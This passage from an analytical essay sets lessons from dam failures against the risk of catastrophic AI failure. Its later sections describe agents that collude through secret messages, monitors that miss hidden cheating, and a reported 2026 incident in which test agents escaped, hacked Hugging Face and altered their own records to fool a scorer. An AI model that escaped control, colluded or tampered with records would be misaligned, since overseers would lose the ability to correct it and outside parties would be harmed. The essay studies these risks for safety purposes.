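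A published explanation of a failure is useful only if the same thing can happen somewhere else. That possibility is less obvious for dams than for cars or aircraft because, as ASDSO notes, each dam has its own designer, geology and history. Duffaut and Larouzée call Malpasset the only known total failure of an arch dam, and EDF found no other dam site with rock as soft. A warning against building thin arches on that gneiss would have helped almost nobody. Engineers learned much more by describing the failure in general terms, as water pressure moving a loose block in an abutment, and then looking for loose blocks elsewhere. The other three failures can be generalized too. Few dams lean on an ancient landslide in schist, as St. Francis did, but water can build up pressure in any undrained abutment. Many reservoirs have slopes like Vajont's, with weak layers tilting towards the water, and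 many earth dams stand on cracked rock, as Teton did.

Engineers also needed time to improve other dams before those failed too. By 1977 the Bureau had built more than 300 major dams and the Corps more than 400, and most were in no immediate danger. Dams with the same weakness rarely fail on the same day, because each has its own first filling, floods and rate of decay. The main exception is a great storm over a single river. Los Angeles had time to make Mulholland Dam, the near-twin of St. Francis, safer. Owners can also improve a dam without rebuilding it, for instance by adding drains or keeping the water lower.

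Such work costs money, so it helps if someone can require it. California gave its State Engineer that power after St. Francis, and France set up a committee to examine its larger dams after Malpasset. GAO couldn't give the Bureau orders, but under a 1970 law the head of a federal agency had to tell congressional committees within 60 days what the agency had done about GAO's recommendations. Vajont is different because no authority can require every country to check its reservoir slopes. ICOLD can only advise, but the checks still spread widely, probably because no designer wanted to be responsible for another Vajont.

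Lastly, water and rock don't change their behaviour because someone is inspecting them. Their behaviour can still be misread, as the muddy water in Mulholland's test holes was, and it can change under load, as Monte Toc's did each time the reservoir rose. But seepage doesn't adapt to get past a filter, so a filter that holds back a certain soil in the laboratory should hold back the same soil in a dam under the same conditions fifty years later. People are less dependable. The crews at Teton stopped sealing the rock and the designers didn't find out, and owners may hide an embarrassing leak. Much of a reviewer's work is therefore watching what other people do.

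### Wildavsky's case for small errors, and Goodin's objection

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes life safer in the long run. Nobody can foresee every danger, so a society that forbids new things until they are proved safe loses the experience that would have made it safer. Wildavsky thought the better strategy was usually resilience, by which he meant learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He wanted very large numbers of people to make small ventures into the unknown. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a Reason magazine article about his ideas, acknowledges that some of these ventures end badly for the people who make them, but everyone else learns where the danger is and can begin to control it.

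Errors need to be small enough for people to recover from them, and dispersed so that one mistake doesn't hurt everyone at once. Dispersal also means people try different things and can compare the results. Copying a design reduces both benefits. Mulholland's staff used nearly the same design in two canyons within a few years, and if they had used it in twenty, a single oversight would have put twenty valleys at risk.

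In the spring of 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky had to defend his earlier claim that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, denied that the accident refuted it. The accident turned out to fit his argument fairly well. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, found that it exposed faults in the plant's management, maintenance, operation and design. It was a financial disaster for the owner, but the average radiation dose to people living within 50 miles (80 km) was less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural and other background sources.

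The political philosopher Robert Goodin objected to relying on trial and error where an error may be irreversible. Trial and error works because people can notice a mistake, undo it or at least survive it, and then try something else. A mistake they can't survive ends the process, however much they learned from earlier ones. Claiming that such a mistake is unlikely doesn't help if the only way to test the claim is to make the mistake.

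Morone and Woodhouse, who studied how the United States regulates toxic chemicals, nuclear power and three other hazards, agreed that people need trial and error for complex problems. But they gave several reasons why it can fail:

- A single trial may cover the whole world and put billions of people at risk.
- The damage may be permanent or nearly so. A polluted underground water source can take centuries to recover.
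- The warning may come too late. Scientists needed about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful, and people went on using it in the meantime.
- There may be too many hazards to watch. American industry was using over 60,000 chemicals.

They found that officials often limited the possible damage in advance, assumed the worst when uncertain, and tested for problems rather than waiting for them to appear. This surprised them, because they had expected to find that regulators had done a bad job. They judged that the country had so far avoided a catastrophe from any of these technologies, though they allowed that this might have been partly luck and that some harm might not have shown up yet.

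Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so the dispute is mostly about which technologies can cause such harm and who has to prove it. It is hard to settle because people have to classify a technology before they have much experience with it.

Dams fit both arguments, depending on whose point of view one takes. The profession could survive even Vajont and learn from it, as Wildavsky would want, but for Longarone the error was irreversible. The people there had not chosen to take part in an experiment, and engineers elsewhere got most of the benefit of what it revealed. This is a good reason not to use trial and error on a finished dam above a town, even if the profession would learn from the result. After each of the four disasters, engineers used what they had learned to move towards prevention, with outside reviews, drains, slope surveys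 and filters, so that they would rely less on learning from future failures.

### Peck's observational method

Engineers also have a way to learn from a structure while they are still building it, so that the errors stay small enough to correct. Ralph Peck set it out in a lecture in 1969, drawing on Karl Terzaghi's practice, and called it the observational method. In outline, the engineers design, measure and adjust. O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, in *The Observational Method*, a conference paper from June 2026, still recommend his eight steps as a checklist:

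1. Explore the ground well enough to know its general nature, though not every detail.
2. Work out the most probable conditions, and the worst departures from them that anyone can conceive of.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure during construction, and predict the readings for those conditions.
5. Predict the same readings for the worst conditions that fit the available data.
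6. Decide in advance what to do about every significant departure that anyone can foresee.
7. Take the measurements and work out what the conditions really are.
8. Change the design to suit them.

The method can save money because engineers build for the likely case instead of the worst case everywhere, and keep the means to strengthen the work if the readings are bad. Peck therefore required that engineers be able to change the design as the work goes on. O'Brien and colleagues rule the method out if nobody can change the design in time, or if the ground or structure might collapse suddenly or progressively, with one part's failure bringing down the next.

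A simple example shows why time matters so much. Suppose that a wall supporting the side of a deep excavation can move 50 mm before it damages the building next door. In the worst conditions it would move 3 mm a day, and a crew needs four days to install extra props. The wall could move another 12 mm while they work, so they have to start by the time it has moved 38 mm. If the props took two weeks, they would have to start at 8 mm, when the readings might still look normal. And if the wall could give way within an hour, no reading would leave them enough time. (The numbers are invented, but O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting the warning level in this way, from the speed of the failure and the time needed to respond.)

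They also mention that engineers mostly use the method to control movement in ground that is far from collapse, where measurements usually reveal little about its strength. Designers still have to work out how the ground might fail.

Three of the four disasters involved some attempt to watch and respond, but the engineers had lost, or never had, the means to correct a problem in time. The operators at Vajont could not safely lower the water fast enough to control the creep of Monte Toc. At Malpasset the valve was too small, and Duffaut and Larouzée explain that the builders had worried about the reservoir filling too slowly and had not considered that it might fill too fast. At Teton, GAO found that the designers had planned no instruments to detect seepage because they trusted their design, and the main outlet was not ready.

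The observational method suits work such as a slow first filling, where calculations already show the design is safe and operators can stop at each level. It would not have been suitable as the main protection for any of these dams, because all of them could fail faster than anyone could respond. The safety margin has to come from the design, with measurements as a check.

### Which conditions were necessary

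Some of the conditions were necessary. If a failure had destroyed the profession, nobody would have been left to learn from it. If the mechanism had been unique to one site, or if every dam with the same weakness had failed at once, the knowledge could not have protected other dams. Some evidence also had to survive and reach people outside the owner's organisation, because an owner may ignore it, as the Bureau did after Fontenelle.

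Complete evidence and a correct diagnosis helped but were not essential, since engineers improved their practice after St. Francis and Teton without them. Knowledge also spread without legal power, as the slope checks after Vajont show. But legal power matters a great deal to people living below dams, because without it, owners who don't want to pay can ignore what everyone else has learned.

The fixed behaviour of water and rock was probably not necessary for engineers to learn from dam failures, but it made the lessons last, which is a large part of why they could learn so much from a few disasters. People can also learn about an opponent that adapts, as locksmiths do from burglaries, but burglars then change their methods and the locksmiths have to start again. Dam engineers seldom have to do this. Terzaghi's filter rule still works, and a young engineer can use it without repeating the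 failures behind it.

People can sometimes meet the other conditions late, but only if the failure was bounded. A government can release a secret report, a geologist can return to a canyon after fifty years, and a legislature can pass an overdue law.

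## Whether an AI failure could be too large to learn from

The reservoir's volume and the valley sides limit what a dam failure can destroy, but failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no obvious equivalent limits. Some researchers fear a failure that would leave nobody able to investigate it. Others expect AI to fail as other technologies do, sometimes badly, but not so badly that the world can't recover.

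AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It is difficult because developers mostly train a system on examples and feedback instead of writing rules for everything it does, so they can't look up what it has learned to pursue.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for an unrecoverable failure has three premises:

1. Some future AI system, or a group of them, will be able to disempower humanity if it tries. Researchers call this ability a decisive strategic advantage.
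2. From then on, the outcome depends on the system's motives, because nothing outside it could stop it.
3. If its motives are wrong, nobody can repair the error afterwards.

If all three are true, there will be a first occasion, known as the first critical try, on which humanity could not recover from an alignment failure. Developers could correct any number of mistakes with weaker systems before then, but they could not correct a failure on that try.

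Whether people could learn from an AI failure depends mostly on whether a system could get enough power to seize control. If one did, only its motives would protect people, and it would be unlikely to let anyone retrain it. If no system gets that far, people can switch off or contain a badly aligned one and then find out what went wrong.

The argument concerns the size of a failure and does not show that one is likely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, notes that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since a person who dies of poison learns nothing from it. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly safe. He adds that people sometimes get hard things right the first time by practising where the stakes are lower, as they did for the moon landing. Whether developers can practise on weaker AI systems in the same way is a separate question.

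In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that people can't manage such a risk by trial and error because the first error leaves no chance to do better. This is close to Goodin's objection to Wildavsky, applied to the whole species.

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that the "first critical try" at AI alignment comes when a system is capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He did not think alignment was impossible, and guessed that with unlimited retries scientists would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He imagined, for example, a system killing everyone by ordering custom proteins by email and using them to build microscopic machines. Nobody has shown that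 this would work, but he offered it as only one possible route.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He complains that people keep misreading the phrase "one shot" to mean that an AI would win instantly, or that nobody can learn anything from earlier systems. He suggests talking about irretrievability instead, and gives three examples.

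NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never heard from it again.

Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry very well, but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months exactly.

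France started building the forts of the Maginot Line in 1929 and based them on what it had learned in the First World War. Its commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell before it could use what it had just learned.

Viking 1 is the most useful of these examples for thinking about AI, because the fault was in the means of repair. Developers who plan to correct a powerful system after releasing it are relying on the correction mechanism still working, whatever else goes wrong. Teton's operators had a similar problem because the outlet they needed to control the filling was unfinished.

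But all three failures did only limited harm to people outside them. NASA later flew copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments on another probe, and France's allies freed it four years after its defeat. Yudkowsky himself says that losing the probe was final for the mission but not for humanity. The examples show that careful people's work can pass every earlier test and still fail the first real one, as dam engineers know from first fillings, but not that an AI failure could reach everyone. Yudkowsky treats a failure on that scale as the obvious default for anything vastly smarter than people, so readers who doubt it will find little in the post to change their minds.

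He answers several arguments that the danger must be smaller. A country can lose a war without any single battle deciding it, so many separate encounters with AI could end in disaster even if most were survivable. The German advance was gradual and France still had no time to rebuild its forts, so a gradual takeover could also leave too little time to adapt. If we relied on several AI systems to keep one another in check and that plan failed, there would be no second attempt.

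Yudkowsky's reply about several systems is his weakest, because if the plan worked well enough that no system or group of systems could ever disempower humanity, there would be no critical try. He compares such plans to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. Carlsmith thinks some kinds of critical try may be avoidable.

### Who could hold a decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.)

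| Who could disempower humanity | What a disaster would require | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, without help from others | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
| A group of agents that can coordinate | All of them try, together | Depend less on AI agents as guards, and block secret communication between them |
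| Agents acting alike within a short period, without coordinating | Enough of them seek power at about the same time | Very difficult, since blocking communication is not enough |
| Agents acting alike over a long period, without coordinating | Enough of them seek power, and people fail to correct one case before the next | Notice and correct each case early |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has this advantage. That would be hard if one system started far ahead of the rest, or could copy and improve itself very quickly.

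Keeping the advantage from a group of AI systems is harder, because the obvious defence against one powerful agent is other powerful agents. A company might need one AI system to stop another from breaking into its computers, and a third to check work that no person can follow. Together these systems might be able to take over, even though none could alone. Carlsmith thinks some group will probably become capable of this if AI development continues unabated. Ordinary software, better-protected equipment and people could do some of the guarding instead. Carlsmith also wants more research into how AI systems coordinate.

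A war or a natural disaster could give many AI agents the same opportunity at once, so they could act alike without communicating. One agent's attempt to seize power could also prompt others to try, either because it has weakened people's defences or because the other agents seek a share of the power.

The length of the period matters because people need time to respond. In an invented example, an escaped agent takes 30 days to contain, and response teams can handle three cases at once. If escapes happen at random, once every 60 days on average, the teams will have more than three cases about 0.2 per cent of the time. If escapes happen every five days on average, that rises to about 85 per cent. The calculation assumes that escapes are independent of each other. A crisis that set off ten at once could overwhelm the teams even if escapes were usually rare.

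The table also shows that an advantage that is hard to prevent can still be hard to use. A single agent only has to try to use its advantage, but a group may fail if some members refuse or report the others. Carlsmith notes that large groups of people may already have something like a group advantage over everyone else. He asks how much everyone else's sense of safety depends on trusting those groups' motives, and how much depends on other things that AI systems might lack.

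He also warns that developers may not know when a first critical try is happening, and that succeeding once doesn't mean they will succeed the next time. Dam operators know when they are filling a reservoir for the first time.

### The case that failures will stay bounded

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued against much of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish ability from power, which they define as being able to change one's surroundings. Many alignment researchers doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on the systems' motives, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power.

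They first argue that society will adopt AI slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners reorganized the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on diagnoses doctors had already made. If adoption is slow, faults like this should appear while few people depend on a system.

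They also expect organisations to restrict what each system can do. Many of the methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay come from older kinds of engineering:

- give a system access only to what its task requires
- make its important actions reversible
- stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit
- have simpler, more reliable systems watch it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, for example, its owner would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. A more capable system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and think developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's inner workings.

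Like Wildavsky, "AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience and prefers many scattered attempts to one central plan, so it opposes restricting powerful AI to a few companies. If many products used the same model, a single weakness could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper acknowledges that some of its measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments therefore can't simply prepare for both dangers, because a measure that reduces one may increase the other.

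Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a big exception because armed forces have strong reasons to give machines power and speed. They accept that a company with an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophe, and they don't claim to know what comes after the period they describe.

In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A medical trial, for instance, takes time however clever the drug's designer is. But other outside limits, such as a system's permissions, last only as long as someone keeps them in place.

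Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a May 2025 essay that no threshold of AI ability will lead to sudden impacts, according to their summary in *At a glance*, a list of their essays. If they are right, a sudden takeover is less likely, but AI agents could still take over by gaining a decisive advantage gradually.

### Critics and the events of 2026

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor think control can work because people using AI will remain about as capable as AI alone. But if the AI that people use consists of powerful agents, Carlsmith's worry about the guards acting together applies again.

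They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, says such predictions are already false or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion matters most for the size of a failure, because a system that can persuade its operators to give it more access can get around limits that depend on those operators.

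In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). That September, after this and other incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions (2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*). They also conceded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

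Slow adoption can't prevent a failure in a system that is still being tested, because nobody has adopted it yet. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so the concession removes one of the protections they relied on when developers know least about a new system. Their argument for limiting power holds up better. They say known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the attack also shows that a leading company may not use them.

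Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This is some evidence against a sudden jump from harmless to catastrophic, but it doesn't limit how severe later failures could be, just as a dam that holds 50 m of water may not hold 60.

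They now also consider it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage over defenders in computer security, although in 2025 they expected it to favour defenders. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough in it. Narayanan still expects the broader changes to happen over decades, not months or years, as he says in Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

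So Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think people could keep AI failures limited, but they don't show that people will. Carlsmith agrees that the world should stay strong compared with any single system. They disagree mainly about whether this will still be possible once the best safeguards are themselves AI systems.

### What would take the place of the valley walls?

Hardware is probably the closest equivalent limit on an AI failure. An AI system runs on chips that need electricity, and few places have enough equipment to run many copies of a very large model. Someone can turn off the power if they know where the system is running and still control the building. Factories and laboratory experiments also take time, which limits how fast a system can act in the physical world. But neither limit is fixed, since companies keep adding chips and a system may find ways to need fewer.

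Most of the other limits on the size of an AI failure depend on people's decisions. A company can widen an AI agent's permissions in an afternoon, and may lose business if it doesn't, whereas a dam's owner can't move the valley walls that confine a flood. Laws can make these limits harder to loosen, but only where governments enforce them.

Dams differ from one another, but one AI model can run as thousands of identical copies. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Among 1,000 different designs, about ten will have such a flaw, and the chance that all of them do is effectively zero. Among 1,000 copies of one design, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average is ten in both cases, but only copying makes it realistic for everything to fail at once. Copies also share the tendencies they acquired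 in training, so they may react alike to the same event. Carlsmith describes this danger of agents acting alike without coordinating.

Copying also has an advantage, because developers who find a flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them, while dam owners have to repair their dams one by one. But a faulty correction spreads just as widely, and after a mistake like the one on Viking 1 there might be no unaffected copy left to use.

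A flood weakens as the reservoir empties, but a program that copies itself can keep growing as long as it finds new machines. If every infected computer infects one more each hour, one infected computer becomes about 1,000 after ten hours and about a million after 20, so a few hours' delay in responding can make the failure much larger. The growth stops when the program runs out of vulnerable machines, so varied software limits the damage even if nobody reacts in time.

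After a dam fails, people outside the valley can send help. But computer networks connect hospitals, banks and power stations in different countries, so an AI failure could reach the victims and their rescuers on the same day. Engineers can reduce this risk, for example by keeping some systems offline and making sure that staff can run a power station by hand. These precautions cost money and are inconvenient, so owners are likely to drop them during long periods without trouble.

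### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once, like Reason's slices of Swiss cheese. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safeguards, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

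Even an unlikely shared weakness can make total failure much more likely. Suppose the ten safeguards are independent except that one condition, with a 1 per cent chance of occurring, defeats them all. The chance of total failure is then about 1 per cent, roughly a hundred million times higher than if they were fully independent. Adding ten more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly reduce that chance.

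Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include very large or sudden gains in ability, systems that pretend to be aligned, and systems that collude. Dung and Mai also considered whether a technique makes a company's products worse, because the company may then not use it.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it, of seven |
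|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a system's answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
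| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker systems, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act on goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to use with current methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Combining them would therefore give much less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses. The most common weakness, which affects every technique except Scientist AI, is that a system may behave well in training but differently in new situations.

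The counts are rough. Dung and Mai based them on reasoning, not experiments, and call the analysis exploratory. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they mark in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, though they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

They also left out monitoring and other controls applied after training, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most, so the results don't show that those controls share the same weaknesses. Whether they do will depend on how companies build them. A monitor based on the same model as the agent it watches might miss the same things or cooperate with the agent, but a physical switch in a power station has little in common with either.

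### Large failures that people could still correct

The number of deaths in a failure doesn't determine whether people can recover from it. An AI-assisted attack on electricity grids could kill many thousands of people and still leave governments, engineers and evidence in place, but a takeover that killed nobody could be permanent if people lost the power to reverse it.

The Flash Crash of 2010 was a recoverable failure. Share prices fell suddenly, and high-speed automated trading may have contributed. Regulators responded with new limits, including automatic halts in trading. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a far worse catastrophe, in which one agent destroys data on most of the world's consumer devices. People would probably recover from that too if offline copies survived and engineers could still build clean machines.

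Recovery would be less likely if repairs depended on the systems that had failed, if people could no longer manage without those systems during the repairs, or if every country had the same problem at once. After a dam fails, investigators can wait for the flood to drain away, but a misaligned AI system might keep acting, and people would have to stop it before they could study it safely.

People could also recover from each failure individually but not from all of them together. In Carlsmith's long-period case, agents seek power separately over months or years, and people lose control only if they fail to correct enough of these attempts. The damage then depends on whether people act on each warning, which the Bureau of Reclamation failed to do after Fontenelle.

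## Whether small AI failures teach enough about large ones

More than ten years before Teton failed, the Bureau of Reclamation could have learned from Fontenelle most of what it needed to build Teton safely. AI developers might likewise learn from small failures how to avoid one that nobody could recover from. That depends on how much a weaker system's mistakes reveal about a stronger one, and on whether anybody acts on those mistakes.

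### The case for learning by experiment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, accepted that there would be a first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that developers could learn a great deal beforehand by running experiments, seeing what fails and improving it, as in other fields. They could, for example, train a small system to deceive people and then test ways of catching it. Christiano was more worried about institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds something more powerful.

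Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers would then catch some clumsy attempts while these did little harm, and have a few chances to correct the cause. They would not get those chances if a system were already good at deception when it first tried it.

Dam engineers have had mixed results with small experiments. Sherard and Dunnigan's filter limits work in full-size dams because the soil and sand are the same as in the laboratory. Ghetti's model of the Vajont reservoir represented the water accurately, but the gravel standing in for the mountainside did not slide the way the mountain did. An experiment on a weak AI system may or may not show how a strong one would fail, depending on whether the weak system already has the fault that would matter in the strong one.

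### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, also thinks highly of trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he wrote that if developers can see problems with AI and fix them one after another, people will probably survive. He therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on cases where this cycle fails. A very fast gain in ability could leave no time for another round of fixes, or a system could behave well until it has power. A problem can also stay hidden simply because nobody knows what to look for.

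Wentworth was especially critical of training from human feedback because it rewards answers that look good to the people rating them. Such training can encourage faults that the raters miss, even as it corrects the ones they notice.

Suppose a system cheats 1,000 times during training and a monitor catches 900 of the cheats. The developers train against everything the monitor catches. Each round removes nine-tenths of the visible cheating but none of the hidden cheating.

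| | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After one round | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| After two rounds | 9 | 100 | 8% |

In this invented example, the developers see cheating fall by 99 per cent when it has really fallen by 89 per cent, and their monitor now misses nearly all the cheating that remains. The figures assume that the system doesn't learn to hide its cheating better. If it did, the result would be worse. An engineer at Malpasset could have made the same mistake, because the compressed rock leaked less while the pressure behind it rose.

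Wentworth doesn't show how many problems will be hidden, and nobody can count them in advance. If researchers learn to read a system's internal activity reliably, they could also catch some hidden problems before the system behaves badly and treat them as ordinary ones.

### Learning anything and learning enough

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky's post of May 2026. Some of his defenders complained that critics kept rebutting the claim that experiments teach nothing, which he had not made. One compared this to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures to pay the rent and is told that selling pictures brings in money. Others replied that Christiano and Marks had been responding to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, not to the new post. They added that if both sides agree that people can learn something, the disagreement is about how much, and the post offers no way to measure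 that.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic because conditions change at the point where failure becomes fatal. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust him with a billion, since he knows ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Repeating the test doesn't help much. If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, researchers can be 95 per cent confident it fails less than 1 per cent of the time in situations like the tests, but they have learned very little about how it behaves in a situation it can tell apart from them.

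Evidence from a series of increasingly capable models could still narrow the disagreement:

- Before testing a stronger model, researchers could predict which old fixes will still work on it, and keep count of how often they are right.
- One team could train a model to have a secret fault, and another could try to find it without knowing what it is. Repeating this with stronger models would show whether the search methods keep up.
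- Developers could trace a fault to the training that produced it, train again without that cause, and check whether the fault stays away in later models.
- They could compare how a model behaves when it appears to believe it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't.

A long run of correct predictions would support Christiano's view, and repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's. Neither result could settle the matter completely, because nobody can safely run the test on a system able to take control.

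### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

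OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, security staff closed the route they knew about and testing resumed. The people in charge of that repair didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Crews at Fontenelle had likewise replaced the soil that washed away without finding out why it was moving.

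OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

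OpenAI also delayed some training. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for its results) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

Another agent got out on 20 September. California later sued OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's account, which no court has tested. In that account, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI detected it within minutes. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened.

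After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so the escape may not have been the only reason. At the end of September OpenAI also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage.

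If California's account is right, OpenAI had cut the time it needed to notice an escape from about a week to a few minutes. That is an improvement, but the company had not yet connected the alarm to anything that would stop the run. People at Teton also saw the leak hours before the dam broke, but they could not stop it.

### What the investigators could see

The outside investigators had much more evidence than anyone at Teton, where the flood had washed evidence away. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents had left messages. The investigators estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there between 7 and 13 July.

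The record had some gaps, and parts of it were false. OpenAI's staff accidentally wiped the agents' earlier messages when they made their repair in early July. The agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people, but a subtler change would have been harder to find. Investigators of dam failures routinely deal with damaged evidence, though seldom with evidence altered by the thing they are investigating.

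The three investigators took no payment and worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report. One removed passage was about how the main model was trained and used. The agreement also excluded the questions that matter most for the next system: how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

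METR's two investigators had planned to stay two days. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they discovered the tampering on the second-to-last day. They would have missed it if OpenAI hadn't invited them back.

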